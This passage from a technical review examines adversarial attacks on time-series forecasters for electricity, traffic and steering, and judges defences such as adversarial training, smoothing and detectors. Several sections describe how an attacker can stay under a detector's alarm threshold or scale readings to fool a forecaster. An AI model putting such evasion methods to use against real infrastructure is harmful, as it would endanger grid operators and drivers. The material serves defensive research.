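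The attacker changed only a few series, but could move each reading in them by up to half of the largest recent value. The aim was to halve or double the forecast for the 24th hour ahead, and Liu and colleagues report whichever of the two did more damage.

The network predicts a probability distribution over outcomes, so Liu and colleagues measured its error by the quantile loss. This compares the outcome with the predicted 10% quantile, 20% quantile and so on up to 90%, and divides the result by the size of the values in the series. On the electricity data, altering one other series raised the loss by 20%, and altering five doubled it. The random version of the attack more than tripled the loss when it altered five series.

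They compared adversarial training with randomised smoothing. Their adversarial training uses a learned attacker, like the NN50 defence in the experiments on wine scores, but this attacker alters only a few series and has no information about which series the real attacker will target. For smoothing, they trained the forecaster on noisy data and then averaged its forecasts over many noisy copies of the input. The table gives the quantile loss under the PGD version of the attack, with all the other series altered.

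| Data | No defence: clean / attacked | Smoothing: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.285 / 0.828 | 0.218 / 0.833 | 0.215 / 0.750 |
| Taxi rides | 1.214 / 2.561 | 1.257 / 2.542 | 1.045 / 2.237 |
| Wikipedia views | 0.165 / 0.628 | 0.080 / 0.445 | 0.233 / 0.219 |
| Road occupancy | 0.228 / 0.464 | 0.153 / 0.424 | 0.184 / 0.197 |

Adversarial training gave the lowest attacked loss on all four data sets, but for different reasons. On electricity, it lowered the attacked loss by 0.078 and the clean loss by 0.070, so nearly all of the gain came from better forecasting in general. On taxi rides, about half of the gain did. On Wikipedia views and road occupancy, the attack barely raised the adversarially trained network's loss, or even lowered it, so the training protected the network. However, it also raised the clean loss on Wikipedia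 by 42%.

Smoothing helped mainly on clean data. It lowered the clean loss on three data sets, but on electricity and road occupancy the attack then raised the loss by more than it did without a defence. Whether smoothing or adversarial training does better depends on the amount of noise. Liu and colleagues used noise of 10% of each reading. On electricity, noise of 30% reduced the loss under attack to 0.734, slightly below that of adversarial training, but raised the clean loss to 0.305.

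Whether adversarial training helped also depended on the measure of error. On electricity, it had a lower quantile loss than no defence for any number of altered series, but a higher average percentage error once the attacker altered three or more. With all nine altered, the percentage error was 125% with adversarial training and 101% without. Percentage error counts a forecast for an hour of low demand as much as one for a peak, while quantile loss gives more weight to hours of high demand and also takes the predicted uncertainty into account. An operator who worries about peaks and one who bills many small customers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

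Some of the results also suggest that the random attack missed the worst case. Against the adversarially trained network on the electricity data, it caused a loss of 0.808 when it altered three series but only 0.527 when it altered five. An attacker who can alter up to five series can choose to alter only three, so the true worst case with five is at least 0.808. The figures for larger numbers of series may therefore make this defence look better than it is.

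### How much smoothing can guarantee

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit for smoothed forecasts. If G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast stays at or below r, a perturbation δ can change this probability by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where d is the number of series and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Suppose that there are ten series, the noise is 100 kilowatts (kW), and the Euclidean length of the attacker's whole perturbation is 30 kW. The probability can then change by at most 0.95, which says almost nothing. The limit for averaged outputs given earlier also applies here, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't contain the factor √d, and gives a much more useful 0.12.

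Neither limit helps against the attack in the experiments, because both allow any change when the perturbation is that large. If the largest recent value is 400 kW, the attacker can change each of 96 hourly readings by 200 kW, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 1,960 kW for a single series. The proof also does not directly cover the smoothed forecasters in the table, because it assumes the same amount of noise in every reading, while the experiments used noise proportional to each reading.

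### Detecting and repairing false readings

Another defence tries to find and repair false readings before the forecaster uses them. Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, compared this approach with adversarial training on hourly call volumes at 100 mobile-phone base stations in Milan. Their forecaster was a recurrent network with only three inputs, the volumes one, two and 24 hours earlier. They call the attack "poisoning", but in the tests it alters the readings given to a trained model.

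In their three-part alternative, a classifier judges whether someone has altered the three readings. If so, a second network, the denoiser, estimates the original values. An ordinary forecaster then makes the prediction. The table gives the MSE when a ten-step PGD attack alters all three readings in every test case. The call volumes run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.3 is 30% of their range.

| ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Detect and denoise |
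|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 |
| 0.1 | 0.0360 | 0.0532 | 0.0327 |
| 0.15 | 0.0499 | 0.054 | 0.0429 |
| 0.2 | 0.0678 | 0.0555 | 0.0553 |
| 0.3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 |
| 0.4 | 0.1737 | 0.0605 | 0.1014 |

The adversarially trained network's error hardly changed with the radius, but on clean data it was almost three times as high as the ordinary network's. The volumes have an average standard deviation of 0.26, so a model that always predicted a station's average would have an MSE of about 0.07. Relative to that baseline, the ordinary network explained about three quarters of the variation in clean data, and the adversarially trained one only about a quarter. Much of the latter's stability came from the fact that its predictions depended little on its inputs.

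The large radius is one likely reason. Ilbert and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3, which is more than one standard deviation, whereas the wind study used 0.15 standard deviations and saw a much smaller rise in clean error. The training procedure may also have contributed. Ilbert and colleagues updated the weights only once per pass through the data, which gave the ordinary network ten updates and the adversarially trained one 15. Learning from altered data is harder, so the adversarially trained network may have needed many more updates. They also computed the training attacks against the ordinary forecaster. The min-max method instead computes them against the network in training, so the attacks follow that network's weaknesses as they change.

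Adversarial training reduced the average error here only when attacks were large and frequent enough. At ε = 0.15 or below, the ordinary network had a lower error even when every test case was attacked. With all three readings altered, adversarial training gave a lower average error if attacks affected more than about 73% of cases at ε = 0.2, 37% at ε = 0.3 and 23% at ε = 0.4. When the attacker could alter only one of the three readings, the ordinary network still had a lower error at ε = 0.3 with every case attacked (0.0372 compared with 0.0532).

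These results also count against the idea that recurrent networks are naturally robust. The recurrent network here had far fewer inputs than the German wind model, yet a perturbation of 0.1, about 0.4 standard deviations, doubled its error.

Detecting and denoising raised clean error by only 9% and gave the lowest error, or nearly the lowest, up to ε = 0.2. But the detection worked poorly. The classifier flagged 39% of clean cases and 39% to 41% of cases in which the attacker had altered all three readings by up to 0.2, so it could not tell the two apart. Ilbert and colleagues explain that such an attack often shifts the whole sequence up or down, which leaves its shape intact. Some of the benefit at these radii must therefore have come from denoising about 40% of cases, whether or not anyone had altered them.

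Ilbert and colleagues also computed the attack against the ordinary forecaster alone. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that the classifier misses or the denoiser makes worse. They argue that a nearly perfect classifier and denoiser would remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, which is true by definition. But defences that had seemed strong often failed when Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each one.

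### An attacker limited by an alarm

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to stay below its alarm threshold. They argue that the risk of discovery limits real attackers more than any fixed perturbation radius does. The detector scores how suspicious the data look and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold gives the attacker less room but causes more false alarms. The attacker may use any perturbation that does not raise the alarm rate.

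Such an attacker can be more dangerous than a norm-bounded one. In some systems, a carefully chosen input can push internal values further and further from normal while barely changing the output. A detector that monitors the output would miss a very large perturbation until the forecasts failed.

Anand and Pappas trained Spacetime, a state-space model, to forecast one customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours from the past 84. A state-space model keeps a list of numbers, called its state. At each step it multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds the effect of the new reading. Before any attack, Spacetime's average percentage error was 6.5%.

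They tried two detectors. The first was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings into two numbers and tries to reconstruct the readings from those numbers. Unusual readings are hard to reconstruct, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. They set its threshold to allow four to five false alarms a month. The second detector triggers an alarm when the forecast error is too large, with a threshold set to allow two to three false alarms a year.

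The attack takes gradient steps that raise the forecast error and stops just before a step that would trigger the alarm. An attacker who kept searching could find undetected changes that do more damage, so the measured errors are lower limits on the damage an attacker could do. For adversarial training, Anand and Pappas first trained the network normally. They then attacked about 3% of the training data and trained the network further (fine-tuned it) on the altered inputs with their original targets.

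### The claimed improvement of 10%

The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of each fine-tuned network on the electricity data under its own kind of attack. In the "fixed size" row, a limit on the perturbation replaces the detector. The last column is a recalculation that subtracts the clean error before dividing by the length of the perturbation.

| Limit on the attacker | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Length of perturbation | Attacked MAE per unit | Added MAE per unit |
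|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 46.4 | 224.9 | 634 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Fixed size | 46.4 | 153.9 | 397 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Forecast-error detector | 46.2 | 107.9 | 236 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Anand and Pappas report that adversarial training with a detector can reduce the attacked error by up to 10%. This figure compares errors of 0.35 and 0.39 from two fine-tuned networks under attacks of different sizes. For the original, undefended network, they give only the clean error on these data, 48.2, and no attacked error, so the experiment cannot show how much protection fine-tuning gave.

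Even the comparison between the two fine-tuned networks is doubtful. The attacked error includes the clean error of about 46, and this fixed part contributes less to the ratio when the error is divided by a longer perturbation. Once the clean error is subtracted, the order of all three networks reverses, although the differences are small. The autoencoder used as a detector limited the attack, but the attacker who had to deceive it still did the most damage in absolute terms, raising the error to almost five times its clean level.

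The low error in the last row is probably due to the detector's threshold rather than the training. The detector raises an alarm when the Euclidean length of the 12 hourly forecast errors exceeds 400, so an attack that avoids the alarm can cause an MAE of at most 400/√12, or about 115, for any forecaster. The measured MAE of 107.9 is close to this maximum.

### Better forecasts or better protection

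Anand and Pappas compared networks before and after fine-tuning on three other data sets, using the autoencoder as the detector and perturbations of the same length for both networks. The table also shows the increase caused by the attack.

| Data | Network | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Original | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0572 |
| Road traffic | Fine-tuned | 0.0127 | 0.0655 | 0.0528 |
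| River flow | Original | 10.62 | 12.06 | 1.44 |
| River flow | Fine-tuned | 7.35 | 10.10 | 2.75 |
| US births | Original | 379.1 | 380.3 | 1.2 |
| US births | Fine-tuned | 366.1 | 367.2 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the attacked error in all three cases, but the reduction came from protection against the attack only for road traffic, where the attacked error fell by 5% and the clean error rose by 6%. This is the usual trade-off, though both effects are small.

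On river flow, fine-tuning made the network's forecasts better in general but more sensitive to the attack. The attacked error fell by 16%, apparently the best result, because the clean error fell by 31%. The attack itself added almost twice as much error as before. An operator would still prefer the fine-tuned network, since its error is lower with and without an attack. On US births, a lower clean error also accounted for 13.0 of the 13.1 points by which the attacked error fell. The attack had raised the original network's error by only 0.3%, so this data set is a poor test of a defence.

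Anand and Pappas attribute the lower clean errors to less overfitting. But extra training alone might have had the same effect, and they did not test this by fine-tuning a network on clean data. Each result comes from only 50 test samples, so small differences, such as those on road traffic, may be due to chance.

### Stability inside the model

Another way to look for weaknesses in a state-space model is to examine its structure. If its nonlinear layers have no effect, the model is linear and its forecasts are y = Hu, where u is the list of past readings and H is a matrix. The largest shift that an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 can cause is then the largest singular value of H, which is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. This extends the earlier result for linear regression to a model with several outputs.

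H contains repeated products of the matrices that update the state. If such a matrix multiplies part of the state by 1.05 at each step, the effect of a false reading grows about 60-fold over 84 steps. With a factor of 0.95, it shrinks to about 1% of its original size. Anand and Pappas conclude that a model with long inputs or long forecasts needs factors below 1. The same reasoning suggests that a developer could limit these factors directly, without adversarial training, though very small factors give the model a very short memory, which may make its forecasts worse.

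Their own test of this idea is weak. They trained small linear models on a noisy sine wave, and the error under attack rose with the length of the input and of the forecast. But in the runs with longer inputs, the factor for the part of the model that processes the input was between 0.87 and 0.93, so growth in that part cannot explain the rise.

### An attack without the model

Anand and Pappas also designed an attack that needs no access to the model. If all the past readings rise by 20%, a forecaster that behaves almost linearly will raise its forecast by about 20%. The attacker can therefore multiply all the readings by the same factor and calculate the largest factor that won't trigger the alarm on forecast error. Suppose that true demand is 400 kW in each of the next 12 hours and the alarm threshold is 400. Raising all the past readings by just under 29% lifts each forecast to about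 515 kW, just too little to trigger the alarm. The calculation uses the true future demand, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

With the forecast-error detector, this simple attack caused much larger errors than PGD. The MAE was 0.261 compared with 0.069 under PGD on road traffic, 922 compared with 380 on US births, and 12.4 compared with 8.9 on river flow. The PGD result on river flow was below the clean error of 10.6, so PGD cannot have come close to the worst case there.

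A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a standard warning sign of a flawed test. The original networks had no defence that could have hidden their gradients, so the fault is probably in PGD, whose results depended heavily on its step size in these experiments. This also casts doubt on the results for the fine-tuned networks, because Anand and Pappas tested those only with PGD. They report the model-free attack only against the original networks, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning protects at all against an attacker who simply scales up the readings.

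## Traffic forecasts: one defence against two kinds of attack

A traffic forecaster takes hundreds of related time series, one from each sensor on a road network, and predicts the next values of all of them. Navigation services can use the forecasts to choose routes, and cities can use them to control traffic signals. In 2023, researchers reported that adversarial training made these forecasters highly robust. In July 2026, a re-test with a different kind of attack showed much less protection.

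### Forecasting a network of road sensors

Traffic on one road depends on traffic nearby, because a queue spreads backwards onto the roads that feed it. Many forecasting models are therefore graph neural networks. The graph has a node for each sensor and links between sensors on neighbouring roads. Each graph layer combines a sensor's readings with those of its neighbours, so after several layers the forecast for one sensor can depend on readings several links away. Other layers extract patterns over time. In the experiments below, the models take the last hour of readings, one every five minutes, and forecast the next hour.

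PEMS-BAY, a common test data set, contains speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and each forecast uses 3,900 speed readings. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) attacked Graph WaveNet, a graph network that learns some of the links between sensors from data. They altered the readings of 10% of the sensors by up to half the range of recorded speeds. This raised the MAE over the whole network from 1.98 to 6.13 miles per hour (mph), even though the attack did not use the true future speeds. Forecasts also got worse for neighbouring sensors whose readings they had not altered.

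The same paper contains an early test of adversarial training on these data. In training, Liu, Liu and Jiang attacked the sensors whose readings most influenced the loss. Under a white-box attack on randomly chosen sensors, the adversarially trained network had an error of 2.47 mph, compared with 6.15 mph for the undefended network. Adversarial training raised the error on clean data only from 2.03 to 2.09 mph.

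### Choosing which sensors to attack in training

Two of these researchers then developed reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT), which Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) describe in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*. Training was unstable when they attacked 80% of the sensors in each round, and the resulting forecaster did worse than one trained with 10%, although they had expected that attacking more sensors would give more protection. Always attacking the best-connected sensors also worked less well than choosing sensors at random each time.

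RDAT therefore attacks a different 10% of the sensors in each round, and a second neural network, the policy network, chooses them. There are about 10⁴⁴ ways to choose 32 sensors out of 325, too many to try, so the policy network picks one sensor at a time, taking its earlier picks into account, and learns from a reward.

The reward is the forecaster's loss after random noise has altered the chosen sensors' readings, minus its loss when the 2022 method chooses the sensors. The first loss alone would be misleading because it falls as the forecaster becomes more robust, however good the choice of sensors. For example, if the two losses are 10 and 8 early in training and 5 and 3 later, the reward is 2 both times, which correctly treats the two choices as equally good.

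This calculation takes little compute because it uses random noise, but it may train the policy network to favour the wrong sensors. The sensors most sensitive to noise are not necessarily those where a deliberate attack does the most damage.

Once the policy network has learned to choose, its weights stay fixed and the main training begins. In each round it picks the sensors, PGD alters their readings, and the forecaster learns from the result. Because the sensors keep changing, the forecaster can lose the protection it gained in earlier rounds. RDAT limits this forgetting through distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of another. Here the model to imitate is the forecaster itself as it was after the previous pass through the data. If x′ is the altered input, the loss is

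$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)+0.4\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,f_{\text{previous}}(x)\big)$$

The second term pulls the forecast under attack towards the earlier model's forecast for the unaltered readings.

### How well RDAT worked in its own tests

Liu, Zhang and Liu tested each forecaster with PGD attacks on 20% of the sensors, twice as many as in training. The training and test attacks both used ε = 0.5 on readings scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the MAE over the whole network when the attacked sensors were chosen at random. Errors are in mph for PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PEMS-D4, which records traffic flow. "Random choice" is adversarial training without the policy network or distillation.

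| Data and forecaster | No defence: clean / attacked | Random choice: clean / attacked | RDAT: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet | 1.78 / 6.42 | 1.89 / 2.19 | 1.80 / 2.02 |
| PEMS-D4, Graph WaveNet | 22.4 / 84.8 | 23.7 / 26.2 | 24.4 / 25.7 |
| PEMS-D4, ASTGCN | 27.3 / 111.9 | 34.7 / 60.9 | 35.0 / 57.2 |
| PEMS-D4, STGCN | 27.9 / 88.6 | 33.3 / 39.8 | 34.3 / 41.5 |

RDAT cut Graph WaveNet's error under attack by about 70% and raised its error on clean data by 1% for PEMS-BAY and 9% for PEMS-D4. With the other two graph networks, RDAT cut the error under attack by only about half and raised the error on clean data by 28% and 23%.

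Nearly all of the protection came from adversarial training in general, not from RDAT's additions. On PEMS-D4 with Graph WaveNet, RDAT beat random choice by 0.5 vehicles, less than the variation between training runs, and with STGCN random choice did better. The evidence on distillation is unclear. The paper credits it with making results more consistent, but states alongside the figures that removing it reduced the variation, presumably by mistake.

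The test attack was also fairly weak. It took five steps of 0.1 each, so it could change a reading by the maximum of 0.5 only if all five steps went in the same direction.

### A false traffic jam on one road

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, a single-author preprint from July, Zhang (2026) questioned whether these tests assume a realistic attacker. Tampering with a fifth of a city's sensors is implausible. An attacker is more likely to control a few of them and have a local aim, such as making a navigation service steer drivers away from one road.

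Averaging the error over the whole network can hide such an attack. When Zhang used a norm-bounded attack on five connected sensors in PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet's error on that stretch of road rose from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. If the forecasts for the other 320 sensors stayed the same, the network average would rise by only 0.06 mph. The re-test therefore measures the error on the targeted road.

The main attack in the re-test has no fixed radius and imitates real congestion, in which neighbouring roads slow down together and speeds change gradually. It alters readings from the five target sensors and their immediate neighbours. Like the detector-limited attacks on single electricity series, it relies on plausible changes rather than small ones.

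In one example from PEMS-BAY, the true speed was 68.1 mph and the attack lowered the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph. An operator would probably mistake the lower readings for the start of ordinary congestion, but the undefended Graph WaveNet forecast a jam at 31 mph.

### Fifteen forecasters under the new attack

Zhang tested five kinds of forecaster on three data sets. One of these, METR-LA, contains speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles. The table gives the MAE on the targeted road under the congestion-shaped attack, in vehicles per five minutes for PEMS-D4 and in mph for the other two data sets. The fourth column shows the error after adversarial training on this attack, and the last column shows the error when that forecaster also has a detector.

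| Forecaster | Data | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | Detector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet | METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Graph WaveNet | PEMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| STGCN | PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| STGCN | METR-LA | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| STGCN | PEMS-D4 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
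| DCRNN | PEMS-BAY | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| DCRNN | METR-LA | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| DCRNN | PEMS-D4 | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| STTN | PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STTN | METR-LA | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN | PEMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN | PEMS-BAY | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| STAGGCN | METR-LA | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| STAGGCN | PEMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

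Across the 15 cases, RDAT reduced the error by a median of only 6%, and in five it left the error higher than with no defence. Zhang calls it "nearly useless" against this attack. That is fair for most cases but not for STTN, where RDAT cut the error from 40.2 to 20.4 on PEMS-BAY and from 36.9 to 13.6 on PEMS-D4. On PEMS-D4 it also beat both newer defences. The preprint does not explain why STTN is different.

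Training on the congestion-shaped attack itself worked much better, reducing the error by a median of 55%. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, the error fell from 47.3 to 13.7 mph. All five forecasters benefited least on METR-LA, which Zhang describes as the noisiest of the three road networks. Graph WaveNet's error there fell only from 30.5 to 29.3 mph.

This protection also depended on how far the attack spread. The attack used in training covered the target sensors and their immediate neighbours. When Zhang extended it to sensors two links away, the error of the STGCN forecaster on PEMS-BAY rose from 13.7 to 25.6 mph, and at three links it reached 34.8 mph. A developer would therefore have to guess how far a future attack would spread, as well as its shape.

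The largest errors in the table exaggerate the danger. The average error on a road can reach 105 mph only if the forecaster predicts impossible speeds, such as negative ones. Limiting the output to a realistic range would help here, as it would with the impossible wine scores. If every forecast had to be between 0 and 80 mph, every error would stay below about 80 mph.

Adversarial training may not protect against accidental faults either. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) found that adversarial training made a traffic forecaster slightly more robust to random noise but made almost no difference when 10% to 50% of the readings were missing. In *SAFER-predictor*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) report better results for missing and noisy data after training a forecaster normally and then fine-tuning it on altered inputs. They designed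 their method for such faults, which may explain the difference.

### Can a forecaster ignore a false jam?

Zhang argues that the protection is weak because a forecaster cannot ignore a false reading that looks like real congestion without also ignoring real congestion. This must be true if the false readings are identical to those from real congestion, as with the falsified temperature in the demand example. Perturbations from ordinary PGD are easier to ignore because they need not follow the patterns of real traffic.

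Work on rare events gives some support to the idea that robustness can make a forecaster less responsive to unusual conditions. In *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied data on events such as crimes and traffic accidents, where most recorded values are zero. Adversarial training worsened predictions for the rare non-zero cases more than for the zeros. Bai and colleagues trace part of this difference to how locations are chosen for attack. Places with events tend to have smaller gradients, so a method that attacks the locations with the largest gradients trains mainly on places where nothing happened.

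However, Zhang's explanation covers only part of the damage. In the PEMS-BAY example, taking the false readings at face value would have given a forecast of about 59 mph. The undefended forecaster predicted 31 mph, so most of its error came from overreacting to a mild slowdown. A developer can reduce such overreaction without making the forecaster ignore congestion, as in the German wind power experiment. Training on the congestion-shaped attack removed most of the overreaction, raising the forecast to 53.9 mph. The remaining error would still increase the estimated travel time by 26%, possibly enough to reroute drivers.

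The false congestion was also an imperfect imitation of real slowdowns. Zhang's own detector distinguished the two almost every time, using the same readings that the forecaster receives. The forecaster therefore had enough information to treat them differently, but it did not learn to do so from adversarial training.

### Adding a detector to the forecaster

The detector is part of a defence called VetTraffic. For each sensor, it calculates how far the reading is from the value expected from the sensors upstream and downstream, and how abruptly the readings change over time. A small graph network turns these two measures into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

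VetTraffic keeps the original readings, because replacing suspicious ones with an average of their neighbours fails if the attacker has altered the neighbours too. Another small network, the adapter, uses the suspicion score and the neighbours' readings to calculate a correction, which it adds to the input of a forecaster already trained on the congestion-shaped attack. The correction starts at zero and the forecaster's weights stay fixed, so the system initially behaves exactly like that forecaster. Zhang then trains the detector and the adapter on clean and attacked data and keeps the version with the lowest error under attack on separate validation data.

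Adding the detector lowered the error in 13 of the 15 cases, and the median reduction across all 15 was 12%. The largest reduction was 9.3 mph, for STAGGCN on METR-LA, although the preprint's text gives the maximum as 6.7 mph. Both exceptions were on METR-LA. STGCN's error stayed at 26.4 mph, and STTN's rose from 20.9 to 21.8 mph because the attack could exploit the adapter. In the PEMS-BAY example, the detector raised the forecast from 53.9 to 60.3 mph, which roughly halved the remaining error.

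Zhang claims that the detector's advantage grows as the attack departs from the one used in training. This held for Graph WaveNet on both data sets tested, where the advantage grew from 2.7 to 3.5 mph on one and from 4.7 to 6.2 vehicles on the other as the attack spread from one link to three. With STGCN on PEMS-BAY, the advantage grew from 1.1 to 3.3 mph and then shrank to 2.0 mph. Even with the detector, the error rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph, so wider attacks remained a problem.

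All these attacks used gradients through the whole system, including the detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion score low. This raised the error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, slightly below the 14.2 mph without a detector. Zhang reports this test for only one of the 15 pairs.

In another check, the error rose steadily from 5.1 to 23.8 as the number of attack steps increased from 10 to 80. Zhang takes this as proof that the adapter does not mask gradients. A steady rise is a good sign, but it can't rule out masking. It also suggests that the errors in the table may be well below the worst case, because the standard attack stops at 40 steps. There is no matching figure for 80 steps without the detector, so the detector's lead may not hold under a longer attack.

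The detector rarely raised false alarms. It flagged 62% to 100% of attacked inputs but none of the quarter of genuine inputs with the slowest traffic. That quarter probably consists mostly of ordinary rush hours, though, when neighbouring roads slow down together. A crash that suddenly stops traffic on one road would be a harder test, and Zhang acknowledges that the detector could mistake some real events for attacks.

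A 2025 thesis by Ka also combines adversarial training with a filter for readings that conflict with traffic physics. It uses both to defend networks that reconstruct current traffic conditions from sensor data.

### What an independent replication should check

Zhang states that the defences performed equally well against the norm-bounded attack in the same set-up but omits the figures. RDAT's result is the most important omission, because without it readers cannot tell whether the re-test reproduced RDAT at full strength before finding it weak against the new attack. The difference in errors on PEMS-D4 also needs explaining. Zhang's undefended forecasters had clean errors of 6 to 7 vehicles on the targeted road, while those in the RDAT paper had errors of 22 to 28 over the whole network. The targeted road may carry less traffic, or the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

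A replication should then separate the effect of the attack's shape from the effect of its strength. Against the undefended Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the norm-bounded attack caused an error of 6.1 mph, while the congestion-shaped attack caused an error of 41.1 mph. The congestion-shaped attack had no fixed limit on size and altered more sensors, so RDAT may have failed because the attack was stronger, not because it looked like congestion. Comparing the two shapes on the same sensors, with the same limit on each reading, would show which explanation is right.

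The claim that the detector barely reduces accuracy on clean data also needs figures, because the preprint gives no clean-data errors for any defended forecaster. These should include a separate error for crashes and other sudden slowdowns, where a forecaster that mistakes real changes for attacks would do the most harm.

The comparison needs more repetitions and stronger attacks. Zhang repeated the training with different random starting points for only three of the 15 pairs, and two of the 13 improvements were below half a vehicle per five minutes. A replication should use many target roads, run the adaptive attack on every pair until the error stops rising, and attack the forecaster without the detector for just as long. It should also test an adapter that receives no suspicion score, since some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than detection.

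## Driving and robot control: predictions that steer a machine

A steering network predicts an angle from each camera image, and the car turns its wheels accordingly. Each turn changes the car's position and therefore the next image. In an open-loop test, researchers run the network on recorded images and compare its predictions with the recorded angles, much as in the forecasting experiments, so the predictions have no effect on later images. In a closed-loop test, the predictions steer a real or simulated machine, and the researchers can count crashes.

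Two networks with the same average error can drive very differently. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and always points one degree to the left of the road's direction drifts sideways by 0.35 metres per second. If the car is 1.7 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.7-metre lane, it has 1 metre to spare on each side and begins to leave the lane after about three seconds. If the one-degree error instead switches between left and right every tenth of a second, the car stays near the centre. A good network will steer back when the car drifts. But drifting also takes the car to positions that careful human drivers rarely recorded, where the network's predictions are probably worse.

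Clean error also matters more when a prediction steers a machine. It affects every journey, with or without an attacker, so a defence that makes steering less accurate can itself cause crashes.

Of the six studies below, one used only recorded images, four used a simulator for at least some of their tests, and one used a physical robot. They date from 2020 to 2022, so their results may not hold for newer networks.

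### Steering angles from camera images

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked three convolutional networks that predict a steering angle between −1 and 1 from a single road image. On 5,614 recorded test images, the networks had RMSEs of 0.09 to 0.11, about half the error of always steering straight ahead. All the tests were open-loop.

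An attack counted as successful if it moved the predicted angle by more than 0.3, about three times the networks' typical error. This threshold measures distance from the original prediction, not from the correct angle. A steady shift of 0.2 would therefore count as a failed attack, although it could take a car off the road.

They tried five attacks:

- IT-FGSM takes five small steps along the sign of the gradient, towards a target angle.
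- Opt searches for a small perturbation that shifts the angle by the required amount, in up to 100 steps per image.
- Opt_uni searches for one perturbation that works on every image.
- AdvGAN trains a second network to generate a different perturbation for each image.
- AdvGAN_uni trains a second network to generate one perturbation for every image.

For adversarial training, they retrained each network five times, each time adding images altered by one of the attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rate in per cent against the original network, then the range across its five retrained versions.

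| Attack | Epoch network | Nvidia network | VGG16 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2 / 39.3–53.2 | 31.8 / 11.2–16.0 | 16.2 / 3.1–7.3 |
| Opt | 91.2 / 90.3–96.8 | 99.3 / 90.3–99.6 | 95.8 / 96.8–100 |
| Opt_uni | 99.9 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.9–100 |
| AdvGAN | 99.5 / 99.8–100 | 99.5 / 99.7–99.8 | 98.0 / 98.3–99.8 |
| AdvGAN_uni | 99.8 / 99.1–99.6 | 96.4 / 89.5–96.3 | 96.3 / 91.8–99.2 |

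Deng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works to some extent against two attacks, IT-FGSM and Opt, but their figures clearly support this only for IT-FGSM. Opt's success rate fell by up to nine points on the Nvidia network but rose in nine of the ten retrained versions of the other two networks.

Even training on an attack gave little protection against it. After training on AdvGAN images, all three networks still failed against AdvGAN 99.8% of the time. One likely reason is that the researchers appear to have computed the altered images against the original network instead of the one in training, as Ilbert and colleagues did. AdvGAN could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, about ten times the largest radius image researchers commonly use. IT-FGSM was limited to much smaller changes, which may be why it was the weakest attack and the easiest to resist.

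The effect on clean error was mixed. The Nvidia network's RMSE rose by 6% to 10%, while the RMSE of the other two networks ranged from 13% lower to 7% higher.

Three other defences also had gaps. Defensive distillation, which used the original network's outputs and internal values, cut IT-FGSM's success against the Epoch network from about 60% to about 10%. It had some effect on Opt and none on the other three attacks. Monitoring the car's graphics processor detected IT-FGSM and Opt, which compute gradients while the car is driving, but Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni, which only add a ready-made perturbation, left almost no trace.

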